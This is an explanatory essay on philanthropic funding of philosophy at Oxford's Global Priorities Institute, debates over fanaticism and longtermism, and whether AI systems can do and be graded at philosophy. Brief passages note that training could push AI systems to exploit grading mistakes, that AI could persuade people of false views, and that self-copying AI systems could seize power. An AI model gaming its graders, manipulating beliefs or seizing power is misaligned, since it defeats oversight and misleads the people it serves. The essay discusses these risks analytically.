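Other critics questioned the ethics. The Global Priorities Institute also published a paper by Karri Heikkinen of University College London, who challenges the claim that longtermism fits a wide range of moral theories. He draws on views that restrict adding up benefits across people. On such a view, no number of cured headaches outweighs one person's life, and someone who thinks this may also deny that a minuscule benefit to each of trillions of future people outweighs saving a child from malaria.

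Christian Tarsney, another researcher at the institute, modelled how quickly our ability to predict the effects of our actions fades with time. He found that longtermism holds up well for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, its advantage comes mostly from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. In those cases, whether to accept longtermism depends partly on how to treat such probabilities.

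### Tiny chances of enormous value

Greaves and colleagues had asked in the 2019 agenda whether expected value is the right guide when a tiny chance of success comes with an enormous reward. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas answered with an example in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*.

Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This looks like a good trade, so the person accepts, and the devil offers another on the same terms. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999:

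years after n swaps = 10^n

chance of getting them = 0.999^n

After 1,000 swaps the chance is still 37%. After 50,000 it is less than one in a billion trillion, so the person has given up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Every swap looked like an improvement, but the whole series looks like a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three kinds of response, and each has a cost:

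| Response | Verdict on the swaps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Every swap is an improvement, and so is the whole series | A nearly hopeless gamble beats a sure thing, however good the sure thing is |
| Timidity | At least one swap isn't an improvement | Avoiding a tiny extra risk can matter more than any gain, however large |
| Non-transitivity | Every swap is an improvement, but the last ticket isn't better than the first | A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C |

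Philosophers call the moral version of recklessness fanaticism. It is the view that, for any good outcome, even a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is worth more. Most people recoil from this, but Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* that the alternatives are worse.

One alternative is to ignore any probability below some threshold. A chance just above the threshold then counts in full, while one just below it counts for nothing. Another is to put a ceiling on how much value there can be, so that extra lives add less and less. In that case, what people should do today can depend on how many people had good lives in ancient times. Suppose the value of n happy lives is n / (n + 1 billion), which never reaches 1, and compare saving a million people for certain with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10 billion:

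| Happy lives in the past | Value added by the certain option | Expected value added by the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00100 | 0.00091 | Certain option |
| 100 billion | 0.00000010 | 0.00000089 | Gamble |

Nothing anyone does now affects past people, so it seems absurd that a donor should have to consult an archaeologist before choosing. Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar problem.

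Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind these objections also count against fanaticism. One of them is that if people know they would prefer an option after learning more, they should prefer it already. An old puzzle shows the problem. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 years of life if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without limit. Whatever the prize turns out to be, a person who maximises expected years would give it up, along with a day of life, to play again. They know this in advance, so by the principle they should prefer a second game minus a day to the first game, even though the two games are the same except for the lost day.

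Russell shows that fanatics can rescue their arguments by restricting the principles to certain cases, though opponents can then ask why the restricted versions should be more credible than the general ones. He concludes that every consistent view is very strange. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney proposes the further option of leaving some of these gambles unranked, so that people don't have to be either fanatics or anti-fanatics.

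### Clearer options, no sign of agreement

The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* dates Wilkinson's paper to January 2021 and Beckstead and Thomas's to July 2021, so the main results came within two and a half years of the published agenda, which is fast for philosophy. Anyone who wants to reject fanaticism now knows much more precisely what they have to accept instead. Dellsén and colleagues measure progress by understanding, and by that measure this was progress.

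There is no good evidence of convergence. Wilkinson replied to Russell in a later paper and defended fanaticism again, and the critics of longtermism didn't persuade Greaves and MacAskill to give it up. Nobody seems to have surveyed decision theorists about fanaticism, or ethicists about longtermism, before and after this work, so opinion could have moved without anyone noticing. But with these results, as with Arrhenius's theorems in population ethics, people still have to choose which principle to drop.

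### An agreement about the Repugnant Conclusion

The closest thing to convergence was the 2021 joint statement in population ethics, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, published in *Utilitas*. Its 29 authors agreed that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate, and that the field had paid too much attention to avoiding it.

This is unusual because philosophers mostly write alone or in pairs. Joint statements are more common in medicine, where doctors need guidance before all the questions are settled. The signatories could agree on a statement because they had to agree on so little. Someone can sign because they accept the conclusion, because they distrust intuitions about enormous populations, or because they think every theory has some implication that is just as bad.

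The statement was convenient for longtermists, because the Repugnant Conclusion is a standard objection to the view that adding happy people makes the world better. If that view is true, preventing extinction matters much more. The Global Priorities Institute's publication list names six of the authors, three staff and three research affiliates. But the others included Yew-Kwang Ng, who had been working on the subject long before the institute existed.

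### What philosophers would have written anyway

The Global Priorities Institute said it favoured projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. This policy was sensible, but the 2019 agenda shows that much of the work had already begun. It cites Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on the value of future lives, his 2009 paper on tiny probabilities, and Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis on the importance of shaping the far future. The thesis already contained an early version of the argument about recklessness and timidity. Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen all worked at Oxford before the institute opened, and they would presumably have gone on publishing.

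The institute probably made more difference by hiring people at the start of their careers. Without it, Thorstad and Wilkinson might have written about something else, or left philosophy for lack of a job. The institute also gave critics and defenders of longtermism a reason to read one another closely. Replies to the papers on tiny probabilities appeared within a year or two, which is quick for philosophers working at different universities. But the institute's output was modest. In the academic year 2020–21, it produced seven new working papers on its central topics, and journals accepted two. It admitted that it had no agreed way to measure its progress beyond crude counts like these, and it paused a project to design better measures when its research manager resigned.

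Academics elsewhere did take up the questions. That year, 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside the institute attended its online workshops, and 48 of them presented research. Outside authors agreed to write 29 of the 33 chapters planned for a book on longtermism, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. One of the institute's researchers said professors at Yale and Michigan were teaching whole courses on longtermism that drew largely on the institute's papers.

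These figures show interest, but the institute invited people to the workshops and commissioned the chapters. A stronger test would be how many philosophers keep writing about these questions now that the institute has closed.

### Whether the funders chose the conclusions

Open Philanthropy clearly influenced the questions. It made the 2021 grant to further its stated goal of increasing the number of people who research humanity's long-run future. Beckstead, whose thesis had defended the importance of the far future, investigated on Open Philanthropy's behalf that grant and the first one. He also co-wrote the paper on tiny probabilities and signed the statement on the Repugnant Conclusion.

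That is an unusually close relationship between a funder and the research it pays for, but the funder doesn't seem to have dictated the results. Beckstead and Thomas set out the drawbacks of every option, including the reckless one that would help longtermists most. The institute also employed Thorstad while he was attacking the case for longtermism, its best-known research programme, and it published his objections in its own series.

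Funders can influence conclusions less directly, through the choice of questions and staff. Asking how to do the most good assumes that doing the most good is an important aim. A philosopher who thinks morality is mainly about what people owe their families or about respecting rights has less reason to apply for a job answering that question. The Global Priorities Institute also said that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, played an important role in its hiring. Its researchers disagreed about a great deal, but probably less than philosophers in general.

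### Two closures at Oxford

The institute later broadened its work. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt, its second director, set out plans for more empirical economics, for psychology, and for contributions to debates about AI. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, and its history doesn't give a reason. The last grant on Open Philanthropy's list is from October 2023, but this doesn't show that money ran out, since the institute had other donors and some grants covered several years.

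More is on record about the neighbouring Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity. Both institutes belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to FHI's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

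The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, who blamed the closure on "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". A former colleague says in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI repeatedly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it. The university had suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a racist email he wrote in 1996, and later reinstated him. He says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure.

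Part of the trouble was that FHI and the faculty valued different things. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty's philosophers wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. GPI was much closer to the faculty's standard, and Ough called it "more academically legible" while it was still open. It closed about 15 months after FHI, so publishing in good journals evidently didn't guarantee its survival. Without a stated reason for the closure, nobody can say whether GPI had similar problems.

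No single organisation appears to have taken over the whole agenda of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). The institute says that a community of interested researchers will continue many parts of its work, and its research agendas are still available. Several of its papers came from people with jobs at other universities, who can keep writing without the institute. MacAskill now publishes with Forethought, whose focus on advanced AI is narrower than the question of how to do the most good. Forethought became independent in February 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*.

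### The missing comparison

The Global Priorities Institute shows that donors can direct philosophical research. With about $20 million, they got a group of able philosophers to produce precise results on questions the donors chose, and got people elsewhere to respond. But without a comparison, we can't tell how much sooner the funding brought those results, or what the same philosophers would have discovered if they had worked on something else.

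In an appendix to the 2019 agenda, Greaves and colleagues listed subjects, including animal welfare, that fit the institute's mission but that it didn't plan to work on for the time being. Someone could count the new arguments and results on these subjects in the years before and after 2019, and do the same for longtermism and tiny probabilities, which the institute did fund. If work on the funded subjects sped up much more, that would be evidence that the money made a difference, though imperfect evidence, because the institute may have chosen subjects that were about to grow quickly anyway.

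## Whether AI systems can do philosophy

If making progress ten times as fast takes a hundred times as many philosophers, no donor can hire enough people, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system. Whether those copies would speed up philosophy depends on how well they could do it and whether anyone could tell if their work was good.

### Why machines might be good at philosophy

In a July 2026 guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues for optimism about AI philosophy, partly because much of philosophy could go as fast as computers can run. A million brilliant AI chemists would still have to wait for clinical trials, but AI philosophers wouldn't need a laboratory to work out what to do in Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this shows only that any progress would be quick, not that there would be progress.

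Another reason to think AI systems could do philosophy is that people already know things they can't verify. They know that stars too far away to see still exist, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago complete with fossils and false memories. Evolution selected people for surviving and having children, not for getting such questions right, and the ability to do philosophy came along with general intelligence. AI developers could aim for that ability directly, so they might eventually do better than evolution.

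The comparison with humans suggests only that machines could become as good as human philosophers, who haven't settled their big questions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that even systems somewhat better than the best human philosophers would probably leave many hard questions open, and estimates, without a supporting calculation, that there is perhaps a 60% chance the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

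Some philosophical knowledge may also require experience. A system that has never felt pain might not understand what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems learn human judgments from human writing, that current models agree that pointless agony is bad, and that developers could try to build conscious systems if that isn't enough. The models' agreement shows that they can repeat a common judgment, which is easier than extending it correctly to a new case. Building conscious systems would mean creating beings that might suffer, before anyone knows how to treat them.

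### Tools for human philosophers

AI could also speed philosophy up by helping people do it. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compare the likely effect to that of writing. They ask readers to imagine that every book, article and notebook disappeared overnight. Philosophers would have to rely on memory and conversation, and most of what dead philosophers thought would be lost. Clay and Ontiveros describe six kinds of tool that they think could make a comparable difference:

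| Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Suggest relevant papers and objections while someone writes |
| Synthesis | Summarise the literature and keep encyclopedias up to date |
| Systematizing | Show which claims support or conflict with which, across different fields |
| Simulation | Answer as a particular philosopher, or a defender of a particular view, might |
| Formalizing | Translate ordinary arguments into logic |
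| Reasoning | Work out what follows from thousands of claims at once |

Their argument has three steps. Philosophers with these tools would find more alternatives to their views, more errors in their reasoning and more new arguments. This would make them more likely to reach true beliefs, or at least to get closer to them. When philosophers in general do so, philosophy makes progress.

The first step is plausible, and ordinary chatbots can now do several of these tasks to some extent. The second is more doubtful because the tools would help every side. A physicalist would find better replies to the zombie argument, and a dualist would find better answers to those replies. Writing seems to have had this effect too, since it let philosophers build on Plato for more than two thousand years without bringing them to agree about the questions he raised. The tools would probably still increase understanding,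 which Dellsén and colleagues count as progress.

### Why philosophy might lag behind

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI and philosophy, and the writer Michael Dickens expect AI to be worse at philosophy than at most other intellectual work. Their main reason is that nobody can check answers to philosophical questions.

Checking matters because of how developers train AI systems to reason. In mathematics, they can have a model attempt a problem many times, use a program to mark the answers, and then make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This works even if nobody can explain how to find a proof, but developers can't do the same with essays on free will because no program can mark them.

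Developers could do without a program to mark AI systems' philosophical answers if philosophers could specify a method for producing good ones, but questions with a reliable method usually stop being counted as philosophy. Companies also have little financial reason to improve AI systems at philosophy, since customers will pay for computer code but not for a solution to the mind–body problem.

Philosophy lacks the agreed methods that mathematics has for checking whether a result is correct. Suppose an AI company published hundreds of new mathematics papers by one of its models. Some might include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians would have to check the rest themselves, but they know how to recognize an error and would probably agree when they found one. If the company published hundreds of papers on free will instead, philosophers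 could check whether the conclusions followed from the premises, but they would still disagree about whether the premises were true.

Dickens thinks philosophical proofs are a partial exception. A system that is good at mathematics might find impossibility theorems like Arrhenius's. He tried this by asking the AI model Claude for three new ones:

| Claude's result | Dickens's verdict |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain between moral theories doesn't provide a way around Arrhenius's theorem | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
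| A view that cares about both total welfare and people's worst complaints either ranks outcomes inconsistently or reduces to a single scale | Uninteresting, because one definition did all the work |
| No AI system can satisfy five reasonable rules of good behaviour | Uninteresting, because it is a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen proved in 1970 |

A reader found that the first proof introduced an axiom and never used it. This was a quick test with three attempts, and Dickens didn't say which version of Claude he used, so it is weak evidence about what the best models can do. The mathematics in these theorems is often fairly simple, and the test suggests that the hard part is finding a set of principles that people care about and don't already know to be incompatible. No program can check whether a set of principles meets those two conditions.

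The same reader had found AI models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general, given how good they are at mathematics. This may be because models learn from existing text, which contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy.

The gap might still close without special effort. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophical ability may come with general intelligence in machines, as it did in humans. But better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent with one another, so a system that started with the wrong beliefs could remain wrong.

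### Graders that train their successors

One of the proposals in the Forethought essay tries to solve the checking problem by relying on judges instead of answers. It works like this:

1. Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than their graders.
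3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers do this with several separate lines of systems, and people trust the answers on which the lines converge.

The plan requires graders to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. People can often do this. Many philosophers can tell that Parfit's work is excellent, though they couldn't have written it. But this ability may fail above some level of quality, and then the next generation would no longer be better than the last.

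Errors can also build up. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a given round of grading rewards better philosophy and not something that merely looks like it. If the rounds are independent, the chance that ten in a row go right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and for twenty rounds it is about 36%. Nobody compares the results with the truth, so nothing would reveal a grading mistake. Training would also push the systems to exploit such mistakes, because it rewards whatever earns high grades, including confidence and good style.

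Researchers face a version of this problem when they use one AI model to grade another's moral competence. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls it an "acute bootstrapping problem". The grader needs the same competence it tests for, so researchers first have to establish that the grader has it.

Even perfect grading might not lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, but compares ethics to biology, where enough competence lets people see that evolution is true. Biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to study, though, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be in ethics. Agreement between separate lines of AI systems would be reassuring only if they were independent. If they had all learned from much the same human writing, they could all have picked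 up the same mistakes.

### Testing rules of reasoning on checkable questions

The other proposal comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising plan:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. Some might put more weight on intuitions, and others on simplicity.
2. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields like mathematics, physics and forecasting.
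3. They ask the systems that do best the questions nobody can check, and trust the answers.

The idea is that a way of thinking that works wherever people can test it will probably also work where they can't. An invented example shows the main difficulty. Suppose developers test three systems and then ask them whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion:

| System | How it forms beliefs | Score on checkable questions | Repugnant Conclusion |
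|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prefers simple theories, even against strong intuitions | 94% | Accepts it |
| B | Gives up simple theories that conflict with strong intuitions | 88% | Rejects it |
| C | Like A in science, but like B in ethics | 94% | Rejects it |

The test rules out B, but it can't distinguish A from C, which differ only on questions that aren't in the test. Preferring A because it uses the same rules everywhere means assuming that what works in physics also works in ethics, which is another philosophical claim that nobody can check.

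Bentham's Bulldog recognises that the right way to reason may differ between the two kinds of question, and that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Combining the views of several high-scoring systems would reduce the influence of any one system's peculiarities, but in the example it would only average A and C. The plan would still help rule out bad habits of thought, because if a system reasons badly about everything people can check, there is little reason to trust it about the rest.

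Both proposals aim at correct answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked on a different goal, AI that does philosophy as humans would. One reason to want this is that a system could reason skilfully and still arrive at values that people would reject even after careful thought. Anti-realists who believe that moral truth depends on human attitudes have an especially good reason to want it. Realists may worry that such an AI would reproduce human errors. Success would also be hard to check, because nobody knows what people would conclude after much more reflection than they have ever done.

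### A competition for ideas

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran an essay competition on how to automate philosophy and wisdom. *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that it attracted 90 entries, only one of which was obviously written by a language model. The judges awarded four main prizes and ten smaller ones, worth $25,000 in total. Ruthenis's essay on defining philosophy came second.

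Rudolf Laine won the top prize, $7,000, for arguing that much of wisdom consists in applying stored lessons from the past rather than working out each problem afresh. Language models should be good at this kind of wisdom, since training distils an enormous amount of human writing into them. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that following inherited practice is wise only in some cases, and that people need explicit reasoning to tell which. He also asked whether anyone should want systems whose deep insights people trust without being able to follow the reasoning.

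Chris Leong won $4,000 for comparing ways to train wise AI. Developers could have an AI imitate people they consider wise, train it on human feedback, or first work out what wisdom is. They could also give decision-makers a large assortment of wise advice and hope some of it helps. Each approach requires somebody to judge who or what is wise, so none avoids the checking problem.

Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for the essay *Should we just be building more datasets?* Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, later helped build a dataset.

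### Whether models can judge an argument

For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the mind. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on measures including how central its target was to the argument and how successfully it attacked that target. They think people can judge arguments more objectively than conclusions, because both sides in a philosophical debate often agree about which arguments are important. The grading plan depends on much the same idea.

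One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting that someone holds a moral belief isn't making a moral claim. The human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, but the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "an excellent critique". A better critique is that the second premise implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. The human raters gave that one between 0.95 and 1.

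This was one of Opus 4's biggest errors, so it makes the model look worse than it usually was. To measure performance overall, Cooper and colleagues calculated how far each rater's scores were from Cooper's, where 0 would mean perfect agreement. GPT-5 was the best of the models they tested:

| Human rater | Critiques rated | Human's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
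| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was clearly behind, but not hugely so, and developers have released stronger models since. The results may overstate the models' ability. The researchers' own long critiques were almost always good, and the AI-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising the style.

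Letting models think before answering has helped a great deal in mathematics, but it made little difference on a test of ranking critiques, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.173. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Dai and Dickens would expect that. Newer models may be different.

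The human raters' scores provide some support for the grading plan. Four raters scored the same 52 critiques, two more scored some of those, and the group then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case the raters largely agreed about how strong a critique was while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct. But the group was small, its members worked on the same project, and three large disagreements remained. One was about how convincing an imaginary case was, which many disputes between professional philosophers also fail to resolve.

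### Tests of moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tests moral reasoning on a much larger scale. For the test, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked to show that they care. An AI judge checked which criteria each model's reasoning met. Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Models that did well in mathematics and coding did no better than others on the test.

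When experts wrote their own high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, they averaged around 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hardly anyone mentions everything on someone else's list of more than 20 points, so the models' scores don't show that they reasoned worse than philosophers.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave models the same task as the experts, which was to write the list. They then measured how much of the experts' list each model had covered:

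| Model | Share of the experts' list it covered | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a small model) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B (a small model) | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule about how general the criteria should be. Rewriting these lists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. They conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original results suggested.

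The original test probably did understate what models know. But two small, weak models covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either listing moral considerations is easy, or the AI judge gave credit for vague points that would fit almost any dilemma. Either way, a good list is poor evidence that a model can decide which considerations matter most, which is usually the hard part of a dilemma.

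Dilemmas written for a test can also be too easy because they highlight the morally relevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared models with professional philosophers and the general public, and wrote new cases that bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Zhu and Lazar summarise the research as showing that models match or beat people under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant details can change the models' judgments. They cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. Irrelevant factors, such as the order and wording of cases, also change human philosophers' verdicts.

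These tests measure how closely a model's reasoning matches what experts think good reasoning should include, not whether its moral conclusions are true.

### Sounding expert and being right

People who judge AI-written philosophy without knowing its source increasingly like what they read. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, asked a group of philosophy students and scholars in China to rate answers to philosophical questions from 1 to 5. Eleven philosophy professors had written some of the answers, and an OpenAI model had written the rest:

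| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on every quality the raters assessed, including originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet the same raters said in interviews that AI lacked originality and couldn't really think philosophically. Perhaps they were prejudiced, and the blind ratings show what they think when they don't know the source. Or perhaps they had seen weaknesses in longer conversations that don't show in a single answer. One rater described attacking a model's defence of free will and said it returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The study was also small. It began with 16 raters, only four of them professors, and each professor answered just one question a year.

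Fluency can make models look more capable than they are. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) compares discussing famous dilemmas with them to talking with a well-trained graduate student. The models immediately recognised the trolley problem and connected it to the standard theories, but their training data included many discussions of it. They also apologised for their limitations and praised the question, and this politeness can be hard to separate from the moral analysis.

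*Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) compares answers to ethical dilemmas from models and ordinary people with those from experts. The models' answers were much closer to the experts' in wording, but only about as close in meaning as ordinary people's were. Models may therefore sound like ethicists partly because they use similar vocabulary.

This matters because people act on moral advice from AI. In the experiment behind *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, then made their own judgment. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. This may be because people welcome any advice that spares them from making a hard choice.

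Dickens worries that training AI to be better at philosophy would also make it better at persuading people of false philosophical views. This would be hard to notice because philosophical views are hard to check. AI advisers could then make people's moral opinions converge quickly without getting them closer to the truth. If people follow advice that comes with no argument, a rapid change in their views wouldn't even show that they had found the reasoning convincing.

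## Whether the answers are needed before advanced AI arrives

If AI systems may one day do philosophy faster and better than people, perhaps people should leave the hardest questions to them. Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI systems far more intelligent than humans.

### Bostrom's case for waiting

Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) quotes Bostrom's argument that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the information sooner. If a mathematician proves a theorem that someone else would have proved five years later, the world gains five years' use of it. That may be worth very little if nobody needs the theorem in those five years.

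Bostrom expects superintelligent AI, or people with enhanced minds, to answer fundamental questions better than today's thinkers can. He therefore suggests postponing some of the "eternal questions" and working to raise the chance that we will have competent successors at all. He wants some of the best minds to switch to problems where an earlier answer makes a difference, including some philosophical ones, while other people continue doing philosophy.

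Some invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose that from 2040, AI systems do as much philosophy each year as 100,000 full-time philosophers. Twenty-five people who start now and work for 40 years each contribute 1,000 philosopher-years. If AI systems would otherwise have had to do the same work, this brings the final answer forward by:

1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 years, or about 3.7 days

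The calculation assumes that 100,000 AI philosophers make 100,000 times as much progress as one. If they duplicate one another's work, so that progress grows only with the square root of their number, early human work is worth more. A hundred people working for ten years would then save the AI systems about four months, which is still not much for a thousand person-years of work.

Häggström, a mathematician, finds only one objection worth discussing, that it may be important for ordinary humans to do the thinking. He rejects it for mathematics because hardly anyone except mathematicians enjoys the proofs. The objection is stronger in philosophy, where many people want to understand the issues for themselves, but they could also do that by studying an AI system's arguments. One of his readers replied that nobody can tell in advance when a result will be needed. Google's early search engine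 relied on a theorem about a hundred years old, so a 50-year delay in proving it wouldn't have mattered, but a 200-year delay would have.

The argument for waiting depends most on whether capable AI philosophers will ever exist, so waiting is a good plan only for someone who is confident that they will. Bentham's Bulldog is fairly optimistic, but still leaves about a 40% chance that nobody could build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Suppose 500 people work on a question, so that 1,000 extra philosopher-years are worth two years of their normal progress. With a 40% chance that AI help never comes, the extra work brings the answer forward by nearly ten months on average, instead of the four days it would if AI help were certain.

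### Decisions that come first

Bostrom's argument covers only answers that nobody needs before AI philosophers arrive, even if we have complete confidence in those philosophers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agree that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs without AI if AI is about to do it much faster. But they think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people go on thinking and negotiating at about their present speed. People would then have less time to make decisions in an event like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its actual speed.

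They describe several ways waiting can fail. A problem may arise before AI can help with it. The chance to deal with it may disappear early, because a treaty takes years to negotiate or a first law sets a precedent. Early choices may also settle who gets to use AI advice and whether that advice is honest or flattering.

Preparing to use AI labour can achieve far more than trying to do its work in advance. If better questions and training data made the 100,000 AI philosophers useful three months earlier, that would add 25,000 philosopher-years of work, 25 times what the 25 people did in their whole careers.

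Some urgent decisions don't need new philosophy. A small group might use AI to take permanent control of a country, which would be very hard to reverse, but nearly everyone already agrees that this would be bad. The harder cases are those in which people have to act and don't agree about the underlying question:

| Decision | Is it hard to reverse? | Does it depend on unsettled philosophy? | Can it be put off? |
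|---|---|---|---|
| Which values to train into AI systems | Not yet, but it may become so | Yes | Only the final choice |
| How to treat AI systems that might have moral status | Partly, since nobody can undo suffering | Yes, heavily | Partly, by not building such systems |
| Who may claim resources in space | Probably, once someone holds them | Yes for their use, less for the rules | Yes, if countries agree to wait |

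**Values in AI systems.** Developers write specifications of how their systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a system that has to obey both the US Constitution and the president should do if the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Developers can't avoid questions like this by leaving values out, because they still have to choose whether a system always goes along with its user's moral views or challenges them.

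Developers can still retrain their systems, but this will get harder if AI systems help to train their successors, or if a government builds them into its army and civil service. The values developers train in now could also distort the systems' later answers to philosophical questions. If a developer trained a system to care only about pleasure and pain, its answer to whether anything else matters would be poor evidence. For these reasons, the choice of values is the clearest exception to Bostrom's argument. But developers don't have to settle ethics first. They can train systems to present several moral views and accept correction, and philosophers can work out which provisional values would do the least damage if they were wrong.

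**The moral status of AI.** Companies already run AI systems in huge numbers, so they can't postpone deciding how to treat them. Besides the question of which systems are conscious, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what counts as death for a being that people can restore from a saved copy, and how to weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies. Companies also have reasons to hide which systems are conscious. They may make companions that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do, and train other systems to deny having any.

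Giving AI systems too little or too much moral weight could be a lasting mistake. If they can suffer, a company might cause an enormous amount of suffering before anyone finds out. If a government gave each copy of an AI system a vote, the system that copied itself fastest could take over. Some precautions can be taken before these questions are answered, such as keeping saved copies and letting systems refuse tasks for good reasons. Others are risky because giving AI systems more freedom could make it easier for them to seize power. Research on which protections are cheap and safe seems more urgent than a complete theory of consciousness, though progress on consciousness would help a great deal.

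**Resources in space.** MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first country or company to build industry away from Earth could dominate everyone else, and that whoever settles a star system first might be able to hold it indefinitely. In March 2025 they expected major new agreements about space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. What to do with distant galaxies depends heavily on population ethics, since the best future on one view may be terrible on another.

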